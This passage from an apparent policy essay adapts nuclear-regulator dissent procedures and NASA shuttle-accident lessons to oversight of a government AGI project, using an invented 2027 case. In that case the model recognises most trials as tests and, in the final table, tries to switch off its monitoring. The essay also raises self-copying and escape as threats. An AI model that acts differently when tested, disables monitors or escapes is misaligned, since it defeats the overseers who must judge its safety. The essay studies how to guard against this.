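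If the position is still in draft, an employee can use *non-concurrence*, a formal refusal to agree to a document. Under NRC (2020), the document's author, contributors and reviewers can use it, as can anyone whose agreement the document needs, but contractors cannot. The employee normally submits a form within five business days of saying that she intends to object. The objection is handled within the document's existing deadline, though the manager who will sign the document should allow more time if the objection needs it. An employee who wants to avoid a dispute can instead ask to have her name removed from the document. This is not a formal objection, but her supervisor must tell the signing manager about her disagreement.

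An employee who wants to challenge a position the agency has already adopted needs to file a differing professional opinion (DPO). She describes the agency's position, her own view, the likely consequences if the agency rejects her view, and some alternatives. She also rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low, and she can nominate people for the review panel. A programme manager then checks that the issue qualifies. The inspector general or another watchdog handles allegations of misconduct, so an employee whose complaint combines misconduct with a technical disagreement has to file the two parts separately.

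The programme manager may arrange for her to meet the official who will decide the case, to look for a quick settlement. If they reach one, she withdraws the DPO. Otherwise the NRC appoints a panel, normally of three people, including one from her list if she gave one. The chair is a senior manager or adviser, normally from another office, and no member may have authority over her. Where possible, the NRC excludes anyone who helped form the disputed position.

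The panel and the employee agree on a short summary of the issues, which makes it harder for the panel to substitute an easier question for hers. The panel then examines records, interviews staff and, if necessary, consults outside experts. It should not consider her qualifications or possible motives.

The panel only advises. The head of the office that issued the disputed document, or a deputy, normally makes the decision and explains it in writing. This is a serious weakness, because an office head who upholds a DPO is admitting that her own office made a mistake. She has some reason to be fair, because her explanation goes into the same file as the panel's report.

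A dissatisfied employee has 15 business days to appeal to the executive director for operations, who runs the agency's staff, or to the commissioners if the employee's office reports to them. Contractors can file a DPO but cannot appeal. Meanwhile the disputed decision normally stands, and the employee must still do the work it requires. Managers can act sooner if a DPO appears to reveal an immediate danger.

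When the case closes, the employee can ask the NRC to publish the file, with her name removed if she prefers. Managers decide how much to release. An employee who wants to keep her name confidential from the start can give an unsigned DPO to a manager or the programme manager, who knows her identity and acts as her *surrogate*, passing messages between her and the panel. The NRC does not accept fully anonymous DPOs, and it warns that a freedom of information request could expose an employee's name.

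The NRC aimed to finish all this in 135 business days, about six and a half months, and to decide an appeal in another 77, but it sometimes took longer. One DPO was about the risk that debris from a burst pipe could block a reactor's emergency cooling. The NRC's file shows that the case reached the responsible office in October 2008, the panel reported in March 2009 and the office head decided in May. An appeal followed in July, nine months after the start.

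### What became of the disputes

Few people use these procedures. NRC staff had filed 63 DPOs since 2008, or three to four a year, according to the agency's *Improving Oversight and Inspection Programs* (2025), a report to Congress in response to the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law on reactor licensing. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) puts the total at about ten a year or fewer when non-concurrences are included. The NRC employs roughly 3,000 people, so at the same rate the 2,000 staff of the invented AI programme would file about two DPOs a year.

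Michael Peck, who had been the senior resident inspector for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at Diablo Canyon, took one dispute through nearly every step of the agency's procedure and lost. Diablo Canyon is a nuclear plant on the California coast, near a fault that scientists discovered in 2008. Peck argued that the plant's licence required its owner to show that safety equipment could survive the shaking the fault might cause, and that the reactors should shut down until it had done so. He tried non-concurrence first, then filed a differing professional opinion (DPO) in July 2013. The agency replied that it had already examined the fault and found the plant safe. The reactors kept running throughout the dispute, and the agency's executive director rejected Peck's appeal in September 2014.

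Clear victories are much harder to find in public records. Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, came closer than most. In 1991 he objected to the agency's reasons for letting plants operate with cracked steam generator tubes. Nearly ten years later, a panel drawn from the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety agreed that several of his concerns had merit. The agency did more research on them because of his DPO but did not abandon its approach to the tubes.

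A DPO can take too long to affect some decisions. In December 2016 an emergency diesel generator exploded at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, leaving one of the reactors with a single working generator. The reactor's licence allowed it to run that way for 10 days. The owner asked for 21 days and later for 62, and the NRC agreed both times. Lochbaum (2017), in *NRC's Decision Making*, reported that staff filed DPOs against these approvals. The 62 days included only about 44 business days, and under the 2023 goals a panel could spend 75 business days on its report alone.

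Dissenters seldom win on appeal either. Of the 63 DPOs, 25 went to appeal and one appeal changed the outcome. This may be because the first decisions were nearly always right, or because senior managers dislike overruling the office heads who work for them, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

The Project On Government Oversight's 2020 review of dissent channels found a similar pattern at other agencies. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach examined the channels at the State Department, the NRC, the US Agency for International Development, the Energy Department, NASA and the Food and Drug Administration's drug-evaluation centre. Many employees called the channels a waste of time and feared retaliation for using them, though some who had used one said they had faced none. The review found few public cases in which a dissent had changed a policy or led leaders to reconsider it seriously.

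The way agencies keep records may partly explain why so few successes are visible. If an NRC manager changes her mind during an informal talk, nobody has to write it down. If an employee wins a quick settlement and withdraws her DPO, the agency does not publish the file, even on its own DPO website. The published cases therefore come disproportionately from disputes that nobody could settle early. This bias does not explain why so many employees expect the channels to fail.

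Some organisations have had no such channel. A 2009 review of the New York Federal Reserve Bank, which supervises Wall Street banks, found that staff had noticed problems before the financial crisis but were afraid to contradict their superiors. It recommended a formal channel that would turn their concerns into recommendations for action. In 2019 two members of Congress tried and failed to create a protected dissent channel for the armed forces and the Pentagon's civilian staff. A government that put its AI programme in the Pentagon might have to create one.

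### The complaint about delay

Supporters of nuclear power make the opposite criticism, that the NRC gives a single dissenter too much power to slow everyone else down. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) reports the views of former NRC commissioners, managers and staff who attended a workshop or gave interviews. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which wants the agency to license new reactors faster, organised the workshop in June 2025.

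Participants complained that differing professional opinions (DPOs) could take years to resolve and distract people from more important safety work. The agency had historically treated every DPO alike, however small the risk. Some participants blamed managers who "aren't technical enough to quash staff", and others pointed out that some dissenters would be content to have their view recorded without overturning the decision. Lutz and Cole recommend that managers ask dissenters at the start what they want, narrow the issue, and match the effort to the risk.

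The participants did not want to abolish DPOs. A former branch chief recalled that without them, many significant concerns might have gone unaddressed. But the participants' views mainly reflect how leaders see dissent, because former leaders outnumbered the kind of specialist who might file a DPO. The positions they had held include five commissioners, four executive directors and only one engineer.

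Congress had already taken up the complaint in the ADVANCE Act, which told the NRC to consider how to keep the effect of a dissent on decisions and schedules in proportion to its safety significance. In its 2025 reply, the NRC said it planned to resolve a DPO in 30 days and a non-concurrence in 20, and to abolish appeals. Staff would use an analysis tool to rate each issue. They would record and close a low-rated issue without further action, review a medium-rated one, and transfer a high-rated one to another process, such as the agency's procedure for emergent safety issues.

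The version that took effect on 6 March 2026 has even shorter targets. According to Nuclear News, the NRC now aims to finish a DPO in 11 to 21 business days and a non-concurrence in 11 to 15, instead of the 59 it used to take. Reviewers put their other work aside until they finish, and the agency does not reopen questions it has already answered. Mike King, the executive director for operations, said the reviews would be as thorough as before. The NRC had tried the new process on two non-concurrences and finished them in an average of 7.5 business days. Two cases are very little evidence about speed and almost none about thoroughness, and neither was a DPO.

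Having reviewers work full time on a case seems a clear improvement, since it saves time without removing any part of the review. Rating each issue first is riskier, because the dispute is often about how serious the danger is. In the invented case, an official who trusts the 0.5% figure might rate the engineer's warning low and close it, even though she is disputing that figure. A safer rule would be to rate the issue as if she were right and let the panel decide whether she is. People could then get a review by alleging a catastrophe, so the programme would also have to require some evidence, such as test results that another researcher can check.

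Whether to abolish appeals is harder to judge. Suppose an appeal takes $50,000 of staff time. At the NRC's success rate, each changed outcome would cost $1.25 million, which would be a low price for preventing an accident but a high one for correcting a minor calculation. The possibility of an appeal may also improve the first decision, because an office head has more reason to explain her decision well if her superior may read the explanation.

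The NRC changed the procedure while it was making large cuts elsewhere. In the spring of 2026 it approved changes that reduce its safety inspection effort by about 38%, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The changes also cover how inspectors screen their findings, and at least one employee had formally objected to new screening rules in what appears to be the same proposal. The NRC staff attached the objection and the manager's answer to the paper they sent the commissioners, who could therefore consider both before they voted. The staff withheld both documents from the public, so outsiders cannot judge how well the manager answered the objection.

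### A resolution channel for an AGI project

Hastings-Woodhouse adapts several of these procedures to a single AGI project under US government control. Her proposal starts with reports that technical teams must make whether or not anyone is worried. Teams would report at regular intervals, such as every quarter. They would also report as soon as a model showed any capability on a list drawn up in advance, and whenever the project increased its *effective compute* by a set factor. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, and the company policies she cites require new tests after it increases by a factor of two, four or six.

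The project would set the capability level that triggers a report well below the level that requires it to stop work, so that leaders have time to think. Reports would go to the project's leaders, its internal auditors and a separate team that monitors risk.

Mandatory reports help because they do not depend on anyone's courage. A team that has to file a report by Friday cannot wait for someone else to speak up. But the rules would have to specify the contents closely. In the invented case, the testers could meet a deadline by sending the director the same 0.5% figure. If the rules had required separate failure rates for trials the model recognised as tests and trials it did not, the testers would have given her the evidence she needed.

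Hastings-Woodhouse wants a channel for resolving the disagreements that remain, because she expects the most important disputes to concern unsafe development of models. She cites the NRC's three-person panel as an example and suggests that the project's internal auditors could serve on a similar one. Contractors could use the channel too. To treat them the same as employees, the project would have to go further than the NRC did by letting them appeal and object to drafts.

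A surrogate would speak for any dissenter who wanted to remain anonymous. This protection is weaker when few people know the facts. If the warning relies on a file that only four people opened, a suspicious manager has only four names to consider. The surrogate could ask the auditors to obtain the file themselves, so that the panel could discuss it without revealing who had noticed the problem. Several engineers could also file a dissent together, as the NRC allows.

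For dangers too urgent to wait for a panel, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a faster route based on CRITIC, the system that US agencies use to alert the president and other senior officials to grave threats. Within a year of the system's start in 1959, critical intelligence was reaching the White House in less than an hour, down from nine and a half hours. According to the fullest public description of CRITIC, which officials wrote in 1979, any government official could write an alert, but only the National Security Agency could send it on. The agency's automated system delivered it to every recipient at once and gave it priority over other messages. The State Department still holds exercises in which staff try to deliver a simulated alert in under ten minutes.

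An AI version would let contractors write alerts too. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the National Security Agency run it, which would keep the project's managers from holding a message back. But CRITIC's record is only about how fast it delivers messages. A president who learns within ten minutes that a model may be trying to escape still needs someone to tell him whether it is. Recipients would also learn to ignore the system if false alarms were frequent. The project should therefore reserve it for events such as a model copying itself to an outside computer, and send disputes over failure rates to a panel.

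No government has tried this design, which draws on interviews with experts and on practice in other fields.

### The invented case in March 2027

Suppose one of the twenty engineers files her objection on Monday 1 March 2027 and the training run starts on Monday 15 March. The table compares the timeline under the NRC's 2023 goals, allowing for public holidays, with that of a panel that must finish before the run.

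| Step | NRC goal in business days | Date under the NRC's goals | Date with a fast panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer files her objection | – | 1 March 2027 | 1 March |
| Programme manager accepts it | 10 | 15 March | 1 March |
| Attempt at a quick settlement ends | 10 | 29 March | 2 March |
| Panel begins | 10 | 12 April | 2 March |
| Panel reports | 75 | 29 July | 10 March |
| Decision | 30 | 10 September | 11 March |
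| Last day to appeal | 15 | 1 October | 11 March |
| Decision on the appeal | 77 | 26 January 2028 | 12 March |

Under the 2023 goals, the programme manager would accept the objection on the day the run started, and the engineer would get a decision almost six months later. Under the 2026 targets, the decision would come between 16 and 30 March, at least a day late. Both timetables assume that everyone meets the goals.

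For the panel to finish in time, the programme would have to choose potential members in advance, give them the necessary security clearances and release them from other work at a day's notice. This takes preparation but does not disadvantage the engineer. The fast panel saves the rest of the time by spending less of it on the review itself.

The panel would have to answer a single question, such as how often the model fails when it does not recognise that it is being tested. It could not examine whether the monitoring works or whether the tests cover the right dangers. The engineer would have an afternoon to correct the summary of her argument, whereas the NRC's directive allowed ten business days. She would probably also know the panel's members, because few people have both the clearance and the expertise.

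The panel would also have less new evidence. Suppose it runs new trials that resemble ordinary use to find out whether the true failure rate is 0.5% or 5%. With 100 trials that the model does not recognise as tests, the panel could side with the engineer if it saw at least two failures. It would wrongly support her 9% of the time if the rate was 0.5%, and wrongly reject her claim 4% of the time if it was 5%. With 300 unrecognised trials and a threshold of five failures, those error rates would fall to about 2% and less than 0.1%. But the model recognised nine in ten of the original trials, so unless the new ones were better disguised, the panel would need about 1,000 trials to get 100 useful results and 3,000 to get 300.

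A 9% or 4% chance of error is tolerable for a decision that the programme can revisit, and much better than having no idea which figure is right. The panel should state the chance of error in its report, and members who disagree should explain why in a separate opinion. A rushed panel that presented its answer as certain might do more harm than a slow one.

The appeal would shrink to a single day, which is enough time to catch an obvious mistake or a conflict of interest but not to re-examine the evidence. The first decision-maker's independence therefore matters more in a fast procedure. If the programme copied the NRC, the director would judge an objection to her own decision to start the run. She would do better to give the technical question to a senior scientist who is not responsible for the schedule, then decide herself what to do with the answer.

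Three people working full time from 2 to 10 March would spend 21 working days in total. Even if staff filed 60 objections a year, about 30 times the NRC's rate, the panels would occupy only about six full-time employees out of 2,000. The complaint that dissent takes too much effort is therefore weak for a programme of this size. Delay is a more serious concern, but a panel that reports before the planned start causes no delay unless it finds a problem.

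The engineer would have had more time if she had objected earlier. The director relied on a written report of the test results, which somebody had to draft and approve. Under a rule like the NRC's non-concurrence process, any engineer who reviewed the draft could have refused to agree to the 0.5% figure. If the rule also required the objection to be attached to the report, the director would have seen both failure rates before she approved the run.

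## Deciding who can stop the work

A training run can start on time even after a panel agrees with an engineer about a failure rate, because the panel may not have the power to stop it. NASA lost two space shuttles after engineers had raised the relevant danger with managers. Official inquiries reconstructed both decisions in enough detail to show where each warning stopped.

### The night before Challenger

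NASA planned to launch the shuttle Challenger on the morning of 28 January 1986, and forecasters expected the temperature to fall as low as 18°F (−8°C) the night before. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the shuttle's booster rockets, worried about the O-rings, the rubber rings that sealed the joints between the boosters' segments. When a booster ignites, the pressure opens each joint slightly, and the ring has to spring into the gap within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber is stiff and moves slowly, so hot gas may get past it.

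The engineers' best evidence came from a launch a year earlier, when the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far. Afterwards Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol seal specialist, found jet-black grease between the rings, a sign that gas had escaped. In *Telecon Meeting*, Boisjoly says the memory of this inspection drove him to oppose the new launch. But a booster launched at 75°F had also leaked a little, which some people took to mean that temperature did not matter. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He had been trying since October to get data on how the rings spring back when cold.

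The full flight record would have helped him, but nobody that evening compared the colder flights with the warmer ones. O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four earlier flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest would have been about 0.3%.

The main teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. and connected Thiokol's plant in Utah with the Kennedy Space Center in Florida and the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters for NASA. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice, so at that point Thiokol could have stopped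 the launch by standing by its recommendation.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they realised that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided to recommend launching, and Thiokol came back on the line to tell NASA. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

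Lund later tried to explain his change of mind to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. He said that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening its managers were trying to prove that the boosters would fail, and they couldn't.

This shift in the burden of proof can reverse a decision without any change in the evidence. Suppose the AI programme in the invented case tolerates a failure rate of up to 1%, and a panel sees two failures in 100 trials that the model does not recognise as tests. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%, which includes 1%, so neither side can prove its claim. The run therefore starts if the engineers have to prove that the rate is above 1%, but is delayed if the programme has to prove that it is below 1%. To prove that, the programme would need about 300 trials without a failure.

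### What the launch officials did not know

The people with the final say over the launch never heard the argument. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, reported to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, and Aldrich reported to Jesse Moore, NASA's head of space flight. Reinartz's deputy suggested early in the evening that they alert Aldrich, but Reinartz decided not to. At about 11:30 p.m. he and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about the rough seas facing the booster recovery ships, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that the problem broke no launch rule and that the people responsible for the boosters had settled it.

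William Lucas, the director of Marshall, heard about Thiokol's concern from Reinartz and Mulloy at about 7 p.m. At about 5 a.m. they told him that the two sides had resolved it and that Thiokol now recommended launching. He did not tell Aldrich or Moore, because he was outside the chain of command for launches and thought the issue was closed. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

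Moore and Aldrich also did not know that NASA had placed a "launch constraint" on the shuttle in July 1985, after O-ring damage in the boosters on an earlier flight. The constraint was supposed to hold back each flight until someone dealt with the problem. It did little to stop launches because Mulloy, who had imposed it, could waive it without telling his superiors, and he waived it for six flights in a row. By this time, according to the Presidential Commission, NASA and Thiokol were treating a faulty joint as an acceptable risk.

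The Presidential Commission concluded that the launch would have been highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known all the facts. It also found that Thiokol's management had changed its recommendation, at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Thiokol could in effect veto the launch, but its managers had a commercial reason not to, and the engineers who wanted to stop it had no vote. The Commission learned of the teleconference from Allan McDonald, according to the Online Ethics Center. He was Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy and had argued against the launch that night.

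### Columbia and the missing photographs

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia took off, a large piece of insulating foam fell from its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers spotted the impact on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage, so they wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces three separate requests for images.

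| Request | Who received it | Where it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January: Bob Page, head of the group studying the launch film | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy | Hale asked a military representative on 22 January to start planning; NASA cancelled within 90 minutes |
| 21 January: Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance | Lambert Austin, a shuttle manager in Houston | Austin asked the military what a request would involve; the same cancellation ended it |
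| 21 January: Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the team assessing the damage | Paul Shack, a NASA engineering manager | Shack told him the next day that the shuttle programme was not asking for outside help |

Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, stopped the first two requests. She asked several senior colleagues whether they had a "requirement" for photographs, and they all said no, but she did not ask the engineers assessing the damage. According to The New York Times (2003), Ham later told reporters that she had spent much of 22 January trying to find out who wanted the pictures and had learned nothing. The board's reconstruction is less favourable to her, because it says Austin told her about White's call and the worried engineers behind it. But the engineers had made her task harder by sending their own request through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain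 of command, so managers thought the pictures were something engineers would like to have, not something the flight needed.

A contractor's manager told Rocha's team that it could have the photographs only if there was a "mandatory need". Most team members could not tell the board what that phrase meant. The team needed the photographs to find out how serious the damage was, but nobody would take them until the team showed that it was serious.

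Without photographs, the team had to rely on software calculations. According to the part of the board's report that Spaceflight Now reprinted, engineers had calibrated the software with debris far smaller than the foam, which was 400 times larger by the board's best estimate. The software predicted damage deeper than the wing's protective tiles, but the engineers discounted the prediction because the software had overestimated damage in tests with small objects. Managers heard at a meeting on 24 January that the foam did not threaten the flight's safety, and the official minutes did not mention the foam.

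Rocha had written an e-mail on 22 January that called the refusal to seek pictures "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but did not send it, because he did not want to bypass the chain of command. A week later the military offered to help, and a senior NASA official accepted on condition that the work did not interfere with the mission, but no pictures followed. On 1 February Columbia broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, and its crew of seven died.

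Ham had said that nothing could be done about any damage, which made looking for it seem pointless. Engineers who studied this for the investigation thought NASA might have been able to rescue the crew with the shuttle Atlantis if it had confirmed the damage early. Secrecy also played a part, because nobody in the mission's operational chain of command had the security clearance to know what military cameras could see. The board found no evidence that anyone had asked how good the pictures would be.

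An AI programme could create the same circular problem for its engineers. In the invented case, the engineer needs computing time to run trials that the model will not recognise. If she has to prove that the model is dangerous to get that time, she will never get the proof. The programme could avoid this by giving each dissent panel a fixed amount of computing time to use without the director's approval.

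### A separate line for engineers

NASA had safety staff in 2003, but they did not act as a check on the shuttle's managers. They frequently accepted critical risks without supporting evidence, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. During the flight, Bryan O'Connor, the agency's most senior safety official, heard about the possible request for photographs and left the decision to the managers.

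NASA's most important change after the accident was to create a *technical authority*, a line of engineers, separate from programme management, whose approval is needed on safety matters. A programme manager who wants an exception to a technical requirement needs the agreement of an engineer who does not work for her. The technical authority also includes safety specialists and doctors, and their funding does not come from the programmes they check.

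NASA also opened an independent engineering centre at its Langley laboratory in Virginia in 2003. The centre can run its own tests and analyses, so an engineer with a doubt can go there for evidence. It would have helped Boisjoly, who had spent months trying to get data on cold rubber.

NASA later adopted a formal dissent rule. Someone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or file a dissent. If she files, she and the manager write down the facts they agree on and why they reached different conclusions, and the case goes up a level. She can take it as far as NASA's administrator. Under this rule, Reinartz could not have kept a formal dissent from Aldrich.

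The danger remained after the reforms. An independent task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next flight, according to BTW Media. On that flight, in July 2005, the shuttle lost another large piece of foam. Before the following flight, in 2006, O'Connor and NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, formally recommended against launching until engineers had redesigned part of the foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the astronauts could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. O'Connor and Scolese did not appeal, and the shuttle returned safely.

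Griffin may have been lucky, but unlike Moore and Aldrich in 1986, he knew who disagreed and why. NASA's reforms made it much harder to keep a disagreement from the person in charge, who could still decide to go ahead.

### Starliner's empty return

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts to the space station on its first crewed flight. Several of its thrusters failed as it approached, and helium leaked from the system that feeds them. The crew docked safely, but NASA had to decide whether to bring them home in the same capsule.

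Boeing argued that Starliner could bring the astronauts home safely. NASA's engineers ran ground tests through the summer and brought in propulsion specialists from outside the programme, but they could not predict with confidence how the thrusters would behave on the way back. On 24 August NASA's leaders, including its engineering and safety officials, decided to bring Starliner back without its crew. It landed safely in September, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

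In this case NASA put the burden of proof where Thiokol's engineers had wanted it, on showing that the flight was safe rather than that the thrusters would fail. The safe landing does not prove that the decision was too cautious, because a capsule with a 5% chance of killing its crew will land safely 19 times out of 20. But stopping was also unusually easy, because NASA could use another company's spacecraft and the astronauts could live on the station while they waited. A national AI programme would also find it easier to stop if it had a fallback, such as an older model that could keep doing essential work.

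NASA's own investigation, which Administrator Jared Isaacman released in February 2026, was much harsher about the flight as a whole. He classified it as a Type A mishap, the agency's most serious category. The investigators found that NASA and Boeing had accepted thruster problems on earlier uncrewed flights without fully establishing the causes. They also found that NASA had let its wish for two companies able to carry astronauts influence engineering decisions. Discussions about the return had become unprofessional, and some staff thought that colleagues who wanted a particular outcome dismissed views that did not fit it.

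NASA's technical authority, engineering centre and dissent rule had existed for well over a decade when Starliner took off. They probably helped NASA make a cautious decision about the return, but they did not stop it from launching astronauts in a capsule with a known problem. They may work best when a danger is already obvious, though one flight is not enough to be sure.

### When the promoter is also the judge

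Griffin could overrule his safety officials because they and the shuttle programme answered to him. Anyone who must be able to stop the head of a programme needs to be independent of that person, as American nuclear officials learned in the 1970s.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and decided which reactors were safe enough to license. Its most damaging dispute was about emergency core cooling, the system that floods a reactor with water if a pipe breaks and the coolant escapes. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, the emergency water largely failed to reach the simulated core. The AEC adopted interim standards in June 1971 and kept licensing reactors. Objections then accumulated at hearings about individual plants, so the AEC held one national hearing from January 1972 to July 1973.

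Some of the most serious doubts came from the AEC's own experts. Two members of its regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had advised against the interim standards before the agency adopted them. Researchers from the AEC's laboratories at Oak Ridge and in Idaho testified that the computer models of emergency cooling were not good enough to rely on. Some Idaho researchers said the headquarters division that funded their work had discouraged them from discussing problems openly.

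Voicing these doubts seems to have hurt the experts' careers. According to contemporary accounts, the AEC moved Rosen to an advisory job away from the work he had led. Alvin Weinberg, who had directed Oak Ridge since 1955 and pressed for more attention to safety, had to leave his post around the end of 1972. He later recalled that Chet Holifield, a powerful congressman who supported the industry, had told him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time to leave nuclear energy. Weinberg had also disagreed with the AEC about which kind of reactor to develop, so safety may not have been the only reason.

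The experts had some influence on the rules. In December 1973 the AEC adopted stricter standards, which lowered the maximum allowed temperature of the fuel's metal casing in an accident from 2,300°F to 2,200°F. The critics thought this was not nearly enough.

Congress abolished the AEC in October 1974, partly because of the dispute and partly because it wanted a stronger energy agency after the 1973 oil embargo. The AEC's research and promotion went to a new energy agency, which later became part of the Energy Department. Its licensing work went to the new NRC, so an engineer there who found a fault in a reactor would no longer work for the people trying to build it. Five commissioners with fixed terms would run the NRC. No more than three could come from one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct in office.

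### The regulator's independence since 2025

President Trump has given the White House much more control over the NRC. In February 2025 he ordered independent agencies to submit their important rules for White House review. In May he told the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite its regulations. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029, without giving a reason. The former NRC leaders in the workshop Lutz and Cole describe met that month, and when they discussed the new orders, they talked about the need for an independent NRC.

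The Energy Department has also taken back part of the AEC's old double role. Another order from May 2025 lets companies in a pilot programme build test reactors with the department's approval instead of an NRC licence. The department therefore decides whether reactors it wants to succeed are safe. In January 2026 NPR, the American public radio network, reported that the department had rewritten its safety rules for these reactors and shared the new versions with the companies before the public saw them.

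A president can speed up reactor reviews by paying for more reviewers, without the power to dismiss an NRC commissioner who votes no. Supporters of that power argue that the NRC had become so cautious that hardly anyone could build a reactor, and that an elected president should be able to change that. They have a point about the delays, but their case for the power to dismiss is the same constitutional argument that supporters make for President Trump's dismissals at the whistleblower agencies. If this argument prevails, Congress cannot guarantee the independence of a similar body for AI simply by writing it into law.

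No court or inquiry has found that these changes made a particular reactor unsafe, and any effect on safety may take years to appear. The changes could affect staff sooner, because an engineer who files a dissent at the NRC now knows that its commissioners could lose their jobs for agreeing with her.

### Stopping a training run

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that any technical employee on a government AGI project, however junior, should be able to halt a training run immediately if they suspect an extreme and imminent danger. The employee would contact a designated person, who would stop the run without needing anyone else's permission. Senior staff would take turns in this role and have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

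The employee would then have to justify the halt, perhaps within an hour, in a report to the project's compliance and risk-monitoring teams. If they found the threat credible, the report would go to the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would have the final say on when to resume. The president could also order a halt.

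Other industries trust junior staff to stop work. Anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to halt it. Airlines train junior crew members to challenge their captain, because investigators have often traced accidents to a failure to speak up. Many construction and manufacturing firms give workers *stop-work authority*, the right to halt an activity immediately while someone examines a danger. The right under US law is narrower. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld a worker's right to refuse a task that he reasonably feared could kill or seriously injure him, but that right would not allow an engineer to stop a whole project.

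The proposed board would consist of civilian technical experts. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing them much like the members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the government's nuclear weapons plants. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The nuclear board can only make recommendations, whereas Congress would give the AGI board the power to forbid a training run. It would judge whether the run was technically safe and leave strategy to others.

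Before a training run could begin, its developers would have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. They would need another after the main phase of training, before anyone in the project used the model, and before the model received access to new systems or data. A supermajority of the board would have to accept each one. Training could resume after a pause only with a new safety case, which would keep the burden of proof on the people who wanted to go ahead.

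This rule may be too strict to last. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely. A government that believes it is in a race may not accept an open-ended pause. It could keep the rule but waive it each time, as Mulloy did with the launch constraint. Requiring a supermajority for every waiver, and sending each one to the president in writing, would at least make it harder to waive the rule quietly.

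### The sabotage objection

A project that lets every engineer stop its work also gives that power to any engineer who is a foreign agent or wants the project to fail. That engineer could falsely claim to have seen something dangerous and delay his country by days in a race.

One option is to let staff request a halt, which the compliance or risk-monitoring team would have to consider quickly. This may be too slow if a model could escape control suddenly. Some researchers think an AI system might improve itself to far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes. Hastings-Woodhouse calls this speculative but not thoroughly rebutted, and thinks letting staff halt work immediately is more cautious. She would require senior approval for any pause of more than an hour, to limit the harm one person could do through sabotage.

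The numbers support her on honest mistakes. If 1,000 of the programme's 2,000 staff can halt a run, and each does so wrongly for an hour once every ten years, the programme would lose 100 hours a year, or about 1% of its time. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a halt wastes little finished work. If an idle hour costs $500,000 and losing control of a model would cost $10 billion, the halts are worthwhile if at least one in 20,000 prevents such a loss.

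But a saboteur could call another halt as soon as the first ended, and a few accomplices could take turns. The programme could limit this by requiring senior approval for a second halt based on the same evidence, whoever asks for it.

The one-hour limit also does not settle what happens if no senior person responds in time. If the run restarts automatically, an engineer who sees a real danger can delay it by only an hour. If it stays stopped, a saboteur can halt it until someone responds. Keeping it stopped seems better, since a programme of this size can afford to have someone on call day and night. Whoever restarts the run should also have to sign for the decision. A named manager would then have to justify going ahead, whereas at Thiokol the engineers had to justify stopping.

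### Who decides on each day

In the invented case, an engineer files her objection on 1 March 2027, and the run is due to start on 15 March. The project's five-member board needs four votes to approve a run, and it approved this one in February based on the 0.5% failure rate.

There is no run to halt for the first two weeks, so the engineer depends on the fast panel. The proposal does not specify what happens to an approval when its evidence turns out to be wrong. The programme would need a rule that suspends the approval, because otherwise the panel could agree with the engineer and nothing would change. In the table, the panel agrees with her, but the board still approves the run after the developers improve the monitoring, which the model then tries to switch off.

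| Time in March 2027 | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The engineer files her objection | The director may postpone the run but does not have to |
| 10 March | The panel reports that the failure rate is closer to 5% than 0.5% | The panel, on the evidence only |
| 11 March | The finding stands and suspends the approval | A senior scientist with no responsibility for the schedule |
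| 12 March | The developers present a new safety case with better monitoring | The board, by four votes |
| 15 March, 9 a.m. | The run starts | The director, but only because the board has approved it |
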